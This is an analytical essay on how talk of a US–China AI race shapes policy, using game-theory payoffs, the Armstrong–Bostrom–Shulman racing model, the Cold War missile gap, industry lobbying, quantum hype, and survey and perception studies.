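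A bigger prize for racing alone can lead both states to race even if they trust each other. If that prize is worth 5, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both then race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. Friendly speeches cannot solve this problem, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race. The two would need an agreement they could enforce.

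If each side instead loses 4 when both race, and the other payoffs in the table stay the same, each side does better by holding back whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the danger of conflict in a race to superintelligence makes mutual restraint best for every state involved.

The prize for racing alone can also be large when a mutual race would be disastrous. If a state gains 5 by racing alone and loses 4 when both race, it should race only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will give way. Each government then has a reason to sound determined to scare the other off, and both may end up racing.

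#### Two lessons from the nuclear comparison

The game shows how the nuclear comparison can support opposite policies. If the comparison makes losing the race look like the catastrophe, a government needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back, but restraint becomes more attractive if the race itself looks like the catastrophe.

A government may fear both disaster and defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of it. Suppose that in the game mutual racing is worth −4 and holding back alone is worth −10. A state should then hold back only if p is above 6/7, the same threshold as when mutual racing was worth 2 and holding back alone was worth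 −4. Fear of disaster therefore guarantees restraint only if a government fears disaster more than defeat.

### How a race affects safety

Governments and companies can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

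Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is how much skill counts relative to skimping on safety. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, that level is 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5 and μ is still 1, both take every precaution and the risk is zero. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little.

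Knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When every team knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If exaggerated reports convinced the leader that it was only 0.1 ahead, it would choose 0.1 and run a 90% risk, even though its rival was no closer than before.

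In the model, race talk could therefore do harm by increasing enmity or by making a lead look smaller than it is. The model does not show that talk has these effects in practice, and it assumes that safety always slows development, that only the first AI matters and that the teams cannot make agreements. If they could, knowledge about rivals might help, since governments would need it to check that promises were being kept. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

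### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States acted on an exaggerated estimate of Soviet missile strength. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. The highest estimates generally came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for president in 1960, accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap".

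In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, and the gap favoured the United States.

The false alarm probably did speed up the arms race, though it is hard to say by how much. Kennedy expanded the missile programmes in early 1961, before the agencies had corrected their estimate, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But Eisenhower had already planned for hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet armed forces had their own reasons to want more missiles.

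Correcting the error did not end the race, and even an accurate statement about a lead can alarm the side that is behind. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. A year later Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

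Khrushchev's boasts worked because Americans could not see how few missiles he had. Governments may make the same kind of error about a rival's AI capabilities because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count them the way intelligence agencies count planes or missiles.

### Who gains from race talk

Technology companies have cited the race with China when asking for public money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

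Companies have also used talk of a race to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes similar arguments against competition and privacy rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that race talk weakens international efforts, reducing them to statements of principle.

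The president has used the argument himself. On 21 May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called off the executive order on government reviews of unreleased models, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Attendance may also have been a reason, as Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a shorter review period than an earlier draft had proposed, and concern about China may have helped to weaken it.

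People use talk of a race to justify different policies. Officials in the Biden administration cited it to justify restricting chip sales to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that winning meant getting the world to use American technology, which is an argument for selling more of it. Anthropic has supported tighter controls and Nvidia has opposed them, each describing its position as the way for America to win.

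When a speaker benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. Critics of race talk have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and also funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

### Hype about quantum computers

Quantum computing is especially open to exaggeration because no country has a code-breaking machine (CRQC) to check the claims against. *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* (Smith, 2022) treats hype as having its own effects, whether or not the predictions come true. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, exceptional expectations can shape military research and how governments perceive threats. They can also hide the gap between what people imagine and what the machines can do.

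Some of these effects are useful. A government that takes an alarming forecast seriously may change its encryption sooner. But it may also fund its own code-breaking machine, which gives a rival that learns of the project a new reason to build one. The rival can also respond with better encryption, so talk of a quantum computing race is more likely to waste money than to start a war.

### What surveys and experiments have found

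The most direct experiment on race talk is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. Some of the Americans in the experiment read a short news article. One version argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Two others warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to humanity's common good.

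The nationalist article did little to change people's views. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, but did not noticeably increase support for cooperation with China. The article quoting Hawking had no clear effect, although it gave much the same warning.

The experiment cannot show how much talk of an arms race matters, because all participants, including those who read no article, first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The nationalist article may have added little to what they had already read. A better test would leave the word "race" out of the comparison group's instructions.

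Many people also saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. Respondents' answers on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

More recent polls suggest that voters' answers depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. In June 2026, 22% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. But when voters had to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Politicians who say the public demands a race whatever the trade-offs are overstating these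 results.

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) studied how Americans react to Chinese attempts at reassurance. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building railways, ports and pipelines abroad. Some read that China was cancelling or restructuring African debts, which costs it money. Others read only a statement that everyone could benefit, or that China deserved the same treatment as the United States. A control group read none of these messages.

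The design reflects an old dispute about whether words can reassure a rival or only costly acts can. Some scholars think neither works, because every state has a reason to hide its intentions. Lin and Ralston found little sign of the supposed American consensus on China, either in how threatening people found the programme or in how they judged China's signals. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that a speech may reassure some American officials but not others.

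### How each side reads the other

American and Chinese experts have both tended to worry that their own side is behind, which could give both countries a reason to hurry. Bresnick contrasts American fears of falling behind in military AI with the long lists of obstacles that Chinese defence experts describe. Ordinary Americans had similar doubts in GovAI's survey. Only 46% rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, while 52% of those asked about China rated Chinese research that highly.

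*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* traces Chinese interest in military AI through 140 journal articles published between 1988 and 2022. Chinese defence writers showed little interest until 2015. Their interest rose after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, which many of them understood as a plan to use AI to widen the American lead. It rose further after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The White House published two reports on AI that year, and China issued its own national plan in July 2017. Some analysts noticed strong similarities between the American and Chinese documents.

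One of the articles argued that China urgently needed to catch up to avoid a "huge generation gap". Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so in a war. American claims about a first-mover advantage may have reinforced that fear, but so might AlphaGo's victory, which showed what AI could do. The articles are from an academic database and mostly by people who favour military AI, so they are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders think.

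Chinese experts seem to give more weight to threatening American statements than to reassuring ones. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese nuclear expert, describes their reaction to American missile defence. They worried about the system for years, although Washington said it was not directed at China. When the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a larger system, one Chinese scholar noted that Washington was publicly aiming such defences at rivals of similar strength for the first time. Chinese experts took this as an open abandonment of nuclear stability.

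A government's claim to be peaceful is weak evidence of its intentions, because aggressive governments say the same. An announcement of hostile aims is stronger evidence, because a peaceful government has less reason to make one, although it may do so to please its own voters.

Broader studies of how the two governments see each other point to both fear and overconfidence. Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing acts out of an instinctive fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. Talk of an American victory in AI could easily confirm that fear. Semafor's *Misunderstandings test US-China ties* reported in May 2026 that one expert saw "dangerous new overconfidence" in Beijing, based on a belief in American decline. It also cited analysts who thought American officials misjudged how much pressure China could bear. Either attitude might lead a government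 to race, whether because it expects its rival to do so or because it expects to win.

Talk of a race can also weaken the people in each country who favour caution. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how words could affect a rival's policy without changing its view of American strength.

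### Whether rivals respond to words or to capabilities

Defenders of race talk can reply that governments respond to what a rival can do and ignore its slogans. China's investments in quantum technology after the Snowden revelations and the American chip controls fit this view. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Chinese analysts see American plans to use AI in nuclear command systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar spiral in which American technology controls and Chinese countermeasures provoke each other.

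Even if this reply is right about rivals, talk could still contribute to a race by raising budgets at home. If a warning about China persuades Congress to pay for more military AI, China may respond to the new capability. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, while companies and officials often cited Chinese competition. AI also improved greatly in those years, so talk does not explain the whole increase.

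The reply is also weaker when capabilities are hard to see. A government has little need to interpret speeches when it can count its rival's missiles, but it has to rely more on what the rival's leaders say when it cannot tell what the rival's unreleased AI models can do or whether the rival is secretly close to a working CRQC.

Researchers could separate the effect of words from the effect of capabilities by looking for times when the two changed independently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AI Manhattan Project in 2024, but none immediately followed. If Chinese officials raised their own spending and cited that proposal, it would suggest that words matter. If they ignored it and reacted only to new models and chip controls, it would support the view that capabilities matter more. In practice, words and capabilities often change together. For example,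 ChatGPT was released less than two months after the Biden administration's first broad chip controls.

An experiment with Chinese experts could more cleanly separate the effect of race language from the effect of advances in capability. Each expert would read one of four descriptions of an American programme, combining a large or small advance in capability with race or neutral language. If the experts recommended more Chinese spending when only the language changed, the language would have an effect of its own. Neither GovAI nor Lin and Ralston tested this, since both surveyed Americans. Serving officials would be hard to recruit and might not answer honestly.

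The best evidence would be the written advice Chinese leaders received before making their decisions, which would show whether their advisers quoted American speeches or estimated American capabilities. Governments usually keep such advice secret for decades.
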